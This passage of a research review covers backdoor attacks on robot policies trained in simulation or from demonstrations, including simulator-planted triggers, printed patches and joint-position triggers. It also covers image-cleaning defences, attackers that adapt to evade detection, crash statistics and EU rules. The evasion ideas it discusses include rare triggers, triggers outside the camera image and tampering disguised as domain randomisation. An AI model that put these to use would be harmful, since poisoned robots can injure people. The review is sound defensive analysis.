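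The team built two tasks, each in simulation and in a laboratory. In Intersection, a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, has to wait for a second Turtlebot to clear a junction before crossing it. In Waiter, a Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. Both robots use a depth camera, which records distances instead of colours. The trigger is a small object in the camera's view, and the attacker wants it to make the Turtlebot accelerate straight ahead and the Fetch robot turn sharply while accelerating.

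Rathbun and colleagues measured attack success rates of 92.3% in Intersection and 93.2% in Waiter, both in simulation rather than on the robots. The rate is the share of triggered states in which the policy's command was close to the one the attacker wanted, not a collision rate. Without the trigger, the backdoored policies earned 5% less reward than clean ones in Intersection and 11% less in Waiter. Both differences are smaller than the variation between backdoored policies from different training runs.

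The hardware evidence consists of videos and of velocity records from two runs per task, one with the trigger and one without. In one video, the Turtlebot starts to stop for the other robot, then sees the trigger, drives on and crashes into it. In the velocity records, it accelerates and almost never turns while the trigger is present. The Fetch robot spins to the left, hits a wall and drops the ball. The appendix doesn't report the number of hardware trials or their success rate.

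These runs show that a backdoor planted by a simulator can work on a physical robot. Rathbun and colleagues believe theirs is the first such demonstration for reinforcement learning. The runs provide little evidence of how often the backdoor works. Even if a trigger succeeds in two runs out of two, the true success rate could be as low as 22%, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The laboratory also matched its simulator more closely than a warehouse would, which favoured the attack. The team made the real and simulated rooms nearly identical and surrounded both with flat walls to keep background objects out of view.

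### Attack strength depends on the benchmark

Rathbun and colleagues compared Daze with two older attacks, TrojDRL (2019) and SleeperNets (2024), both of which can read and change the rewards. The table gives the attack success rates in simulation for policies trained with PPO.

| Simulated task | Type | Daze | TrojDRL | SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | Atari game | 99.3% | 88.2% | 100.0% |
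| Frogger | Atari game | 99.9% | 95.7% | 100.0% |
| Pacman | Atari game | 99.4% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Breakout | Atari game | 97.6% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| HalfCheetah | MuJoCo | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% |
| Hopper | MuJoCo | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% |
| Reacher | MuJoCo | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% |
| Intersection | Robot task | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% |
| Waiter | Robot task | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% |

The older attacks succeeded in 88% to 100% of triggered states on the Atari games, but in only 0% to 66% on the three tasks in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. SleeperNets did much better on the robot tasks. But in Intersection, the policies it poisoned earned a third less reward than clean ones when the trigger was absent, which an acceptance test would probably reveal. In Waiter, its success rate varied so much between training runs that the backdoor probably worked almost every time in some runs and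 hardly ever in others.

The low MuJoCo figures may be due as much to the adaptation as to the attacks. TrojDRL and SleeperNets originally targeted policies that choose from a fixed list of actions, such as the buttons of a game. The MuJoCo and robot tasks need continuous commands, so Rathbun and colleagues had to extend both attacks. They suggest that attacks on rewards may need more novel extensions to work reliably in such tasks. Three of these researchers also created SleeperNets, so they had no obvious reason to make it look weak.

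Daze's success also depends on the training algorithm. In Breakout, at the same poisoning rate, it succeeded in 97.6% of triggered states with PPO and 74.1% with DQN. In HalfCheetah, its success rate was 92.4% with PPO and 99.5% with TD3, another standard algorithm.

Judging a defence therefore requires knowing how well the attack worked without it. If SleeperNets succeeds in 3% of triggered states in HalfCheetah after a defence is added, the defence may have done nothing, because the rate was already 3%. A defence that reduced Daze from 92% to 3% on the same task would have removed almost all of a working backdoor's effect. BehaviorGuard's Breakout trial did start with a working attack, since the trigger sharply reduced the undefended policy's score. But testing a defence only on Atari games doesn't show whether it can stop a strong attack on continuous commands, which most robots use.

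### Why existing defences fit a malicious simulator poorly

Rathbun and colleagues did not test any defences against Daze. They argue that no existing defence applies directly, partly because many need clean data. For example, the projection method by Bharti and colleagues needs clean observations, which an operator with only the malicious simulator does not have. Rathbun and colleagues also say that their earlier work had already defeated this method and another, BIRD, by using evasive triggers.

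The tampering also resembles domain randomisation, so an attacker could hide Daze among the usual disturbances to images and commands. For example, the team's physical depth camera sometimes returned zeros for part of an image when a bright object was in view. A simulator that imitated this fault would look realistic, and an altered image might pass for the same fault. Training for real robots can involve hundreds or thousands of simulated runs at once, far more than anyone could inspect by hand. Rathbun and colleagues say that tampering with rewards is easier to detect because a reward is a single number that the operator can check.

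A malicious simulator could also defeat a defence that searches for triggers. In Daze, a policy that responds to the trigger loses no reward during training and does damage only after deployment. Plan2Cleanse searches for events that reduce the reward, so it would probably find nothing if the operator ran it in the same simulator. A search for high cost would probably fail for the same reason.

The argument about clean data is weaker when the operator owns the robot. The attacker controls the simulator but not the robot's sensors, so the operator can record observations on the robot in a place without triggers, much as Bharti and colleagues suggested for self-driving cars. Those recordings could help a defence that cleans inputs, but would help less with monitoring the behaviour of a policy that may already be backdoored. As an immediate precaution, Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source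 or in-house simulators, whose code engineers can inspect, but warn that inspection can miss an attack.

### Printed triggers on a TurtleBot3

In *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained all the policies in simulation but report success rates only on hardware, unlike Rathbun and colleagues, who report them only in simulation. They used a TurtleBot3 Burger, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner, which had to reach a goal in a room with fixed obstacles.

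The attacker in this study could alter a small part of the training data, but not the reward function, the design of the neural network or the robot's control software. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor in front of an obstacle. The attacker wanted the robot to turn left, turn right, drive straight or stop when it detected the patch.

The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without the trigger (clean success) and how often it followed the attacker's command with the trigger present (attack success). TRPO, like PPO, is a standard training algorithm, and BadRL is another older attack.

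| Attack | Clean success, PPO | Attack success, PPO | Clean success, TRPO | Attack success, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | Not reported | 93.4% | Not reported |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA, by Huang and colleagues | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the older attacks are weak. First, the policy combines the camera image with other sensor readings, such as distances from the scanner. The attacker can choose the patch but not these readings, which vary from run to run, so a fixed patch may work in one situation and fail in another. Second, the robot's control software limits its speed, smooths its movements and brakes before collisions, which can weaken or block a harmful command from the policy.

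The trials do not separate these causes. When Huang and colleagues trained their own attack with one fixed patch instead of patches of varying appearance, the attack's success rate with PPO fell from 83.5% to 43.4%. The control software was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. But a fixed patch is also more sensitive to lighting and viewing angle, which is how Huang and colleagues explain the result. They report no trial in which the camera's view stayed the same while the other readings changed.

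It is also unclear how much of the older attacks' weakness comes from the hardware. SleeperNets' 21.3% success rate is well below its 100% on Atari games, but above the 0% to 7.5% that Rathbun and colleagues measured on simulated MuJoCo tasks. The attack may adapt badly to continuous commands. Success rates for the same policies in the team's own simulator would have helped settle the question.

Huang and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran. The uncertainty on a rate of 83.5% would be about ±16 percentage points with 20 trials and about ±5 with 200. They also do not report how often a clean policy does what the attacker wants when the patch is in view. A robot approaching an obstacle has to turn one way or the other, so some of the turns they counted as successful attacks may have been normal avoidance.

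Heavier poisoning raised the attack's success rate to 89.4% but lowered the clean success rate to 81.6%. An attacker who wants a more reliable trigger may therefore end up with a policy that performs noticeably worse in an operator's acceptance tests.

### Robot arms trained from demonstrations

Studies of robot arms report success rates both in simulation and on hardware, which neither wheeled-robot study does. The arms run vision-language-action models (VLAs), large models that map camera images and a written instruction to movements. VLAs usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations and have no cost budget, so the results are only indirect evidence about safe RL.

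In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested attacks in simulation and in 200 trials on a seven-joint Franka arm. One existing backdoor, TabVLA, makes the arm open its gripper and drop what it is holding. It succeeded in about 94% of simulated trials but only 20% of real ones. A change of trigger may explain part of the difference, because the team used digital marks and added words in simulation but a physical object in the real trials.

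The BackdoorVLA attack makes a robot arm carry out a sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. With the same vision-language-action (VLA) model, it succeeded in 48% of trials in simulation and 50% on the arm. The model's clean performance was 76% in simulation and 60% on the arm, so the backdoor transferred better than the ordinary task. The trigger combines an object with a phrase in the written instruction. A real camera may show the object differently, but the text reaches the model unchanged, which may explain why the attack still worked on the arm. The similar success rates may also be partly luck, since the rates for the four simulated task sets ranged from 10% to 82% and the arm performed different tasks.

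In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who are not the PNAct team, use the starting position of the arm's joints as the trigger. Their attacker can alter some of the model's training recordings and later set the arm's starting position, as a maintenance technician might. The team compared this attack with TrojanRobot and BadVLA, which rely on visible objects. They tested all three on a low-cost arm, the SO-101, using five models and five tasks, including opening a drawer and inserting a peg, with 100 trials per task.

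In simulation, the three attacks had similar success rates, between 79% and 82% when averaged over all the models and tasks in the published tables. On the physical arm, the new attack succeeded in 94% of trials and TrojanRobot in only 56%. Methods that filter or compress camera images hardly affected the new attack, because its trigger is not in the image.

Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful if the task fails while the trigger is present, but some tasks also fail without the trigger. The lowest attack success rate on the arm was 36%, for a model with the TrojanRobot backdoor. That model failed 13% of the time without the trigger, so the trigger probably accounts for only about 23 percentage points. In one set of long simulated tasks, a model with the new backdoor failed 46% of the time with the trigger and 52% without it, so the published attack success rate of 46% is no evidence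 that the trigger had any effect.

Li and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with some of the attacks they tested. One attack, which used an adversarial image and no poisoning, appeared to work better on the arm (42.5% of trials failed) than in simulation (about 25%). But the arm also failed in 40% of trials with the BackdoorVLA models when no trigger was present, so ordinary failures could explain much of the increase.

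### When simulation overstates or understates an attack

The table compares the reported attack success rates. The figures for TrojanRobot, BadVLA and State Backdoor are averages over all published models and tasks.

| Attack | Trigger | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabVLA | Marks or words in simulation, an object on the arm | 94% | 20% |
| TrojanRobot | Visible object | 79% | 56% |
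| BadVLA | Visible object | 82% | 67% |
| BackdoorVLA | Visible object and a phrase | 48% | 50% |
| State Backdoor | Starting position of the arm | 82% | 94% |
| Daze | Object in the depth image | 92–93% | No rate reported |
| DGBA | Printed patch | No rate reported | 76–84% |

The three attacks that depended on recognising an object by its appearance succeeded more often in simulation than on the real robot, by 14 to 74 percentage points. The attack that also used text succeeded about as often in both, and the attack that used joint positions succeeded more often on the real robot. A likely reason is that text and joint readings reach the model almost unchanged on a real robot, while camera images vary with lighting and viewing angle. This fits the small-car trials by Lambertenghi and colleagues, in which sensing explained more of the disagreement between the simulator and the real car than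 movement did. However, the simulated and physical tasks differed in both arm studies, so the sizes of the gaps are only a rough guide.

For policies trained by reinforcement learning, these results don't show whether simulation overstates or understates a backdoor's success on physical robots, because neither wheeled-robot study reports success rates for both. The results for arms suggest that the 92–93% for Daze may be too high for a warehouse with varied lighting and clutter. The depth camera might reduce that error because it ignores colour and texture, but it has its own faults.

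The sim-to-real gap is not reliable protection against backdoors, because an attacker can choose a trigger that still works on a physical robot. Even an unreliable trigger is dangerous if the robot encounters it often. If a trigger works one time in five and each encounter is independent, the chance that it works at least once in ten encounters is 89%.

The gap can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Researchers who tested a defence against TabVLA on the Franka arm might credit it with a fall in attack success from 94% to 20%, even though the same fall occurs without any defence.

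None of these hardware trials measured cost against a budget. The PNAct trials did, but only in simulation. PNAct's trigger, an arrangement of vases, would probably be less reliable on a physical robot, because a real scanner might miss a vase or misjudge its position.

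## Defences tried on physical robots

Three studies from 2026 tested backdoor defences on physical robots, all with policies learned from demonstrations. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026; not the AttackVLA team) tested a defence called Bera on desktop, humanoid and industrial robots. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested its defence mainly in simulation but also on one physical arm. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) attacked two commercial arms and then tried a defence in five runs.

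All three defences look for the trigger in the camera image, remove it and give the cleaned image to the policy, without changing the policy's weights. Bera and TrustVLA share several researchers, so their results do not independently confirm each other.

### How the defences find and erase a trigger

The models in the Bera and TrustVLA trials divide each image into small patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. The model processes the tokens in many layers, and attention weights determine how much each token influences the others. Li and colleagues found that attention in the early layers was much the same with and without a trigger. In the later layers, it moved from the objects the robot had to handle to the trigger. Bera uses this shift as follows:

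1. It collects tokens from about a fifth of the robot's successful runs and calculates their mean μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together.
2. For each token b in a new image, it computes the distance s = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ). If a token were a single number, s would be z², the quantity in BehaviorGuard's drift score. Tokens with a high s are unusual.
3. It sorts the tokens into six groups by the attention they receive in the middle and later layers, and keeps the group with the most attention.
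4. It hides the patches that are both unusual and in that group. A separately trained network then redraws them from the rest of the image.

Step 3 always selects some patches, even in a clean image, so only the distance test prevents needless redrawing. Replacing this test with a random choice of patches lowered a combined score for clean performance and resistance to attack from 87.5 to 57.5 out of 100. Blanking the suspicious patches instead of redrawing them lowered it to 68.3.

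TrustVLA also checks whether hiding a region makes the model's internal activity look normal again. For each patch, it calculates how much evidence E the model has accumulated for all its possible outputs, and converts this into an uncertainty

u = V/(E + 2V),

where V is the number of possible outputs. Fu and colleagues found that a trigger makes the uncertainty nearly the same across the whole image. They suggest that the trigger multiplies the evidence for many patches at once. For example, if two patches have evidence of 2V and 8V, their uncertainties are 0.25 and 0.10. If a trigger multiplies both amounts of evidence by ten, the uncertainties become 0.045 and 0.012, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.15 to 0.03.

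The risk score combines this loss of variation with the total evidence and with unusual variation in the earliest layer. A small set of clean episodes from where the robot will work determines the threshold. When the score exceeds it, TrustVLA looks for patches that receive more attention in the later layers than on average. It temporarily hides small groups of them, up to 16 of the image's 256 patches, and recalculates the score. If hiding a group brings the score below the threshold, TrustVLA fills in that region from its surroundings. If no group does, it reports a problem, and the robot is meant to stop.

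Fu and colleagues prove a conditional limit on the error that remains after an image is repaired. Suppose the model's internal representation of the repaired image is within a distance η of its representation of the same image without the trigger. If the action changes by at most L per unit of distance, the action for the repaired image is within L × η of the action for the clean one. But an operator can't measure η without a clean version of the image. The limit also doesn't cover models that choose from a fixed list of actions, where a tiny change can switch the choice.

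Zhang and colleagues' simpler defence uses clean demonstrations to work out which parts of the image matter for the task, such as the screws and containers in a sorting task. It then finds regions elsewhere in the image that attract the policy's attention, and removes them before the policy receives the image. This avoids damaging the useful parts of the image, but the defence can't remove a trigger placed there.

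### Results on the robots

Li and colleagues collected 1,600 demonstrations, 100 for each of four tasks on each of four robot platforms. The tasks were grasping a drinks can, lifting a cube, pulling out a tissue and shaking hands. The triggers were a red bottle cap, a round block and a checkerboard image. The attacker's chosen actions included hitting a teddy bear or the table. The main trials used the checkerboard, which covered 10% of the camera's view.

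The reported poisoning rate for the training data is 30%, but 60 of the 100 demonstrations in each set had triggers. If each model was trained with only one of the three triggers, about a third of its data would have been poisoned, which is close to the reported rate.

Zhang and colleagues tested an attack on a FANUC arm and an xArm 6, which sorted screws by colour or moved items from a table onto a tray. The attack made the arms drop an item while lifting it when a trigger, an ordinary workshop object, was at the edge of the camera's view. Poisoning five demonstrations, a tenth of the total, was enough for the attack to work. Across both tasks and both arms, the attack succeeded in 36 of 40 runs with the trigger, and the arms completed the task in 37 of 40 runs without it.

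Fu and colleagues ran two tasks on a six-joint Piper X arm: putting toy strawberries in a bowl, and placing a block on a plate and stacking another on top. The trigger was a purple wooden block.

The table combines the hardware results. Bera's counts are converted from published percentages. They cover two models, OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, but the recovery result covers only DexGraspVLA. The industrial-arm figures are for the sorting task, the only one with a defence trial.

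| Result on physical robots | Bera | Industrial-arm defence | TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs for each published result | 30 | 10 without defence, 5 with it | 30 |
| Attack succeeded, no defence | 224 of 240 | 19 of 20 | Not reported separately |
| Attack succeeded, with defence | 16 of 240 | 1 of 5 | Not reported separately |
| Task completed, no trigger or defence | 204 of 240 | 18 of 20 | 45 of 60 |
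| Task completed, defence but no trigger | 199 of 240 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Task completed, trigger but no defence | Not reported | Not reported | 2 of 60 |
| Task completed, trigger and defence | 89 of 120 | 5 of 5 | 39 of 60 |

The strongest evidence is for Bera, which reduced the attack success rate from 93% to 7%, while performance without the trigger fell only from 85% to 83%. With the best competing defence, DeDe, which hides random parts of the image, the attack still succeeded in 44% of runs. Even at a 7% success rate, the attack has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent encounters with the trigger.

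Even when a defence prevents the attacker's action, the robot may not complete its task. With Bera protecting DexGraspVLA, the robot completed the task in 89 of 120 triggered runs (74%) and carried out the attack in 10. It did neither in roughly 21 runs, many of which may be ordinary failures, since the protected model also failed in 17 of 120 runs without a trigger. Li and colleagues say recovery on the can-grasping task improved from 6.67% to 83.33%, but the lower figure matches their result for UNICORN, another defence, and they give no recovery rate for the undefended model.

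The industrial arms completed the task in all five defended runs, but five runs are too few to show that the defence is reliable. The true success rate could still be as low as 55%, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. It is also unclear how the attack succeeded in one of these runs when the arm still completed the task. The arm may have dropped a screw, picked it up again and finished, but Zhang and colleagues do not say so.

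They also tried retraining the policy on a small amount of clean data. With the largest amount, the attack still succeeded in three of five triggered runs, and the arm never completed the task. Fu and colleagues found similar persistence in simulation with INFUSE, an attack designed to survive clean retraining. The retrained models did well without the trigger but failed every triggered run. These results suggest that adapting a downloaded policy to a warehouse's own robots may not remove a backdoor.

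### TrustVLA in simulation and on the arm

TrustVLA is the only one of the three defences with both simulated and physical results. The fairest comparison uses the same type of model, π0.5, and the same poisoning method, BadVLA. The table gives task success rates, averaged over four sets of simulated tasks and over the two physical tasks.

| Condition | Simulation | Piper X arm |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 90% | 75% |
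| Backdoored model with trigger | 0.3% | 3% |
| Backdoored model with trigger and TrustVLA | 81% | 65% |

TrustVLA restored about 90% of the trigger-free success rate in simulation and 87% on the physical arm. This suggests that the defence can transfer, but the comparison is not strictly paired because the arm performed different tasks and used separately trained models. The simulated figure is also an average across sets of tasks, and the success rate with the defence ranged from about 91% on the easiest set to 61% on the hardest.

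On the arm, TrustVLA restored success in 15 of 30 strawberry runs and 24 of 30 block runs. The 95% confidence intervals for these rates are about 33% to 67% and 63% to 90%. The strawberry result also looks better in the published measure of attack success than it does in practice. That measure is

attack success = max(0, (p₀ − p₁)/p₀),

where p₀ is the success rate without the trigger and p₁ the success rate with it. For the strawberry task, p₀ was 17/30 and p₁ under defence was 15/30, so the published attack success is only 11.8%, even though the arm failed half its runs. The poisoning had damaged ordinary performance too. An unpoisoned model completed the task in 26 of 30 runs, so an operator might have rejected the poisoned model before a trigger ever appeared.

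The arm trials did not include runs with the defence but no trigger, so it is unknown how often TrustVLA raises false alarms on hardware or whether it harms clean performance there. In the main simulated trials, with the OpenVLA model, it raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean episodes for each of two attacks. In a separate check on simulated recordings, the false alarm rate was 17.2% with five clean calibration samples and 2.5% with 40. Forty samples is a small requirement compared with PolicyGuard's 20,000 episodes. Calibrating in the robot's own workplace should also avoid part of the calibration shift described earlier, as long as no trigger is present at the time.

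### Added delay

If a defence slows a moving robot's decisions, a correct action may come too late. Zhang and colleagues measured how many sorting cycles an arm completed in ten minutes. On a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, it completed 31 without the defence and 32 with it. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer designed for robots, it completed 32 without the defence and 29 with it, so the average cycle took about 21 seconds instead of 19. A difference of one or two cycles could be chance, and the counts do not show the longest delay before a single command.

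Fu and colleagues report times for each request to the model, but only in simulation. The model, OpenVLA, took 103 to 114 milliseconds on average. TrustVLA's own work averaged 6 to 21 milliseconds in clean runs and 16 to 50 milliseconds in triggered ones. It searched for a trigger region in only 3% to 8% of the requests in triggered runs, so the delays on those requests were much longer than the average. Dividing the extra time by the share of requests with a search gives about 0.4 seconds per search. A delivery robot travelling at 1 metre per second would cover 40 centimetres in that time unless its control software slowed it down.

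Li and colleagues do not report how much delay Bera adds. Each of their demonstrations pairs one image, taken before the movement, with the sequence of joint positions that follows. A robot that works this way could wait for a cleaned image before moving. A vehicle or delivery robot has to process new images while it moves, so it has less time to clean each one.

### Changes in the scene and adaptive attackers

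Li and colleagues varied the positions of objects between runs and put the trigger in random places in the camera's view. They also tried different triggers, trigger sizes and amounts of poisoning. Bera was least effective against the red bottle cap, which looked like an ordinary part of the scene. An attacker could easily leave a bottle cap in a warehouse, where it would be less conspicuous than a checkerboard.

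The physical trials of TrustVLA used one trigger object and fixed starting arrangements. In simulation, Fu and colleagues varied the trigger's appearance, size and position, and the attack's success rate with the defence on stayed between about 0% and 9%. They also placed harmless white or grey patches in one simulated task to see whether anything unfamiliar would set off the defence, and none did in 40 runs. A working warehouse has far more variety than these tests, including reflective jackets, damaged boxes and new signs.

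None of the three studies reports a hardware trial with deliberately changed lighting. Dimmer light might make a trigger harder for the defence to find while leaving it strong enough to activate the backdoor, and a new shadow might cause a false alarm.

Only Fu and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker, and only in simulation. The attacker trained the backdoored model so that its internal evidence looked similar with and without the trigger. TrustVLA still detected the trigger in all 50 episodes at each of two attack strengths, and the attack success rate with the defence in place was at most 6.3%. The attacker tried to avoid detection but did not try to mislead the search for the trigger region. Fu and colleagues do not claim that TrustVLA resists adaptive attackers in general.

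Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker could get around their defence by putting the trigger on an object the robot has to handle or on the arm itself, but they did not test this. The arm might hide the trigger from the camera as it moves and make the attack less reliable, but an attacker could choose an object that stays visible.

### Triggers outside the image

Cleaning the camera image cannot remove a trigger that reaches the policy in another way, such as the starting joint position Guo and colleagues used in State Backdoor or a phrase in a written instruction. On a delivery robot, the trigger could also be a laser scan, a battery reading or a wheel-speed measurement. TrustVLA might detect unusual internal activity caused by such a trigger, but there would be no image region to repair, so its safest response would be to stop the robot.

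Methods that monitor a policy's actions do not depend on where the trigger enters, but the sign of a backdoor can differ between settings. When Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard on simulated benchmarks, backdoored policies had more widely spread drift scores than clean ones in the Atari game Breakout, but more narrowly concentrated scores in a contest between simulated humanoids. These results don't show which pattern to expect on a physical robot, such as one working among people.

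### Demonstration-trained policies and safe RL

The policies in all three hardware studies learned to copy recorded movements. Their training used no cost signal or cost budget, and the trials measured completed tasks and successful attacks, not accumulated cost. These studies are only indirect evidence about safe RL, like the attacks on robot arms in the previous section.

Cleaning images also cannot help if an attacker has falsified the cost signal, because the policy then behaves unsafely without any trigger in the images to remove. Learning from demonstrations has no cost signal to attack.

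Task success is a poor test for a backdoor like PNAct. If the delivery robot completed 95% of its deliveries both with and without the trigger, Fu and colleagues' measure of attack success would be zero, however unsafely the robot behaved. Bera has a related weakness because it takes its reference images from successful runs. If the backdoored robot still delivers parcels when the trigger is present, the reference set can include images of the trigger, making it look normal.

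Erasing part of an image can create a hazard. The vases in PNAct's trigger, for example, are also obstacles, so a defence that painted over them might deactivate the backdoor but would also hide the obstacles. A defence could also hide a person in an unusual jacket if it mistook them for a trigger. A robot with a separate laser scanner might still detect the obstacle, but its policy would then receive contradictory information from its sensors. Measuring cost in a trial could reveal this harm, which a count of successful attacks alone would miss.

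Bera and TrustVLA both use the attention weights of large models, and TrustVLA also uses the part of the model that produces words or action codes. Many policies trained by reinforcement learning have neither. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy in the TurtleBot3 trials covered in the previous section as a small image network combined with 36 laser distances. An engineer could still redraw parts of the robot's camera image but would need another way to find the trigger.

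The TurtleBot3 policies learned by reinforcement learning, but not by safe RL with a cost budget. A collision gave a reward of −1 and ended the run, while driving straight at full speed gave 0.22 per step when no obstacle was close. The collision penalty therefore equalled about five steps of reward, apart from the future reward lost when the run ended. Ray and colleagues argued against this kind of fixed penalty. Huang and colleagues also did not test any defence.

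### The missing direct test

No published trial appears to have tested a poisoning defence on a physical robot whose policy was trained under a cost budget. This finding is tentative because the literature search was limited and relevant trials might be described in other terms, such as fault tolerance or control-system security. Each of the closest studies lacks at least one element of such a trial.

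| Study or method | Reinforcement learning | Cost budget | Poisoned policy | Defence tested | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNAct | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SPiDR | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| BehaviorGuard, Plan2Cleanse and PolicyGuard | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| TurtleBot3 attack by Huang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bera, TrustVLA and the industrial-arm defence | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

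Combining results from different rows does not replace a direct test. Bera's trials show that cleaning an image can stop most attacks on the robots tested, and SPiDR's trials show that an unpoisoned policy can keep its cost within budget on hardware. If engineers used the two methods together, Bera's changes to the image could lead the policy into situations not covered in training, and its cost on the robot could then exceed the budget, with or without a trigger.

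## Operating records and safety rules for vehicles and robots

Without a direct trial, evidence could still come from machines already in service. Researchers built every poisoned policy described so far for experiments. Robots or vehicles in service may also have been poisoned, but finding out would require a systematic search of recall notices, crash databases and security disclosures.

Even if a search of these records found no poisoning attacks, that would be weak evidence that none had happened. A car that swerved because of a backdoor would do the same damage as one that swerved because it misread a lane marking. US crash reports for driverless cars record the worst injury, whether an airbag opened and a short description of events, but not why the policy chose an action. Investigators would recognise a backdoor only if they examined the model or happened to reproduce the trigger.

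### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in the US and publishes its crash and mileage data. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The approximate crash counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

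| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |

The human rates come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding motorways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, Waymo's analysts give more weight to the places where its cars drive most. They count crashes regardless of who caused them. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

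The analysts could not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and none of the cities gets much snow. The benefit varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than expected at the human rate, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, separately compared driverless cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even trivial contact, so IIHS first estimated which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles met that standard, and that 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

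ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The overall injury result is similar to Waymo's own, which makes the company's figures more credible, though both analyses use crash reports that Waymo filed.

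In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics argue that comparing new cars with expensive sensors to an average fleet, including old cars and distracted drivers, mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that combined figures can understate unusual cases and minor incidents. These are fair objections to the size of the benefit, but they don't make it likely that Waymo's cars injure people more often than human drivers do in the same places.

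The figures describe a complete driving system, so they cannot be credited to one training method. Other companies do not have to publish comparable mileage. The US reporting order covers public roads, so it does not apply to a delivery robot inside a warehouse.

### Why safe miles say little about a backdoor

Crash rates are useful evidence of ordinary safety because future driving will probably resemble past driving. A backdoor breaks this assumption because the attacker can decide when the trigger appears.

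Suppose an operator believes there is a 1% chance that its fleet has a backdoor. If the attacker has never shown the trigger, the fleet's record would be the same with or without the backdoor, and the operator should still believe 1% after 271.3 million miles. Now suppose the trigger also turns up by accident about once in a billion miles, always works, and causes a crash that investigators would recognise. The chance of no such crash over that distance is

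e^(−271.3/1,000) = 0.76,

so a record without one lowers the operator's estimate only from 1% to about 0.76%. If the trigger turned up once in 10 million miles, the operator would expect about 27 such crashes, and their absence would almost rule out the backdoor. A long record is therefore good evidence against triggers that are common in traffic. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would choose a rare one.

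Averages can also hide an attack that has happened. If a trigger caused 30 serious crashes in one day, Waymo's total would rise from about 3 to 33, which is still 43% below the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. Cars with the same software would share any backdoor, whereas human drivers make most of their mistakes separately. Infobae puts Waymo's fleet at nearly 4,000 vehicles.

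Software updates weaken the evidence further. The 271.3 million miles cover several years and many versions of the software, so the good record of earlier versions would help to hide an attack that poisoned the latest one. Before releasing a new version, Waymo decides whether it is safe enough through a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The crash record serves only as a check after release.

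Operating records would be more useful for finding an attack after it began. An operator that kept sensor recordings could search unexplained crashes and near misses for a shared object, place or sequence of events. The operator would have to examine individual cases, because the crash rate would not reveal the pattern.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data ("data poisoning") or on pre-trained components used in training ("model poisoning").

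This wording clearly covers edited recordings and a downloaded policy with a backdoor, but it does not mention simulators. An attack like Daze, in which the simulator itself plants the backdoor, probably counts as manipulation of training data, but a maker that checked only its stored datasets could miss it. Article 15 also sets no maximum attack success rate and no rule for checking a simulator against physical tests. Under Article 9, makers must test their systems against measures and thresholds that they themselves choose beforehand.

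These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products already under EU safety law, and to 2 December 2027 for the other AI they cover.

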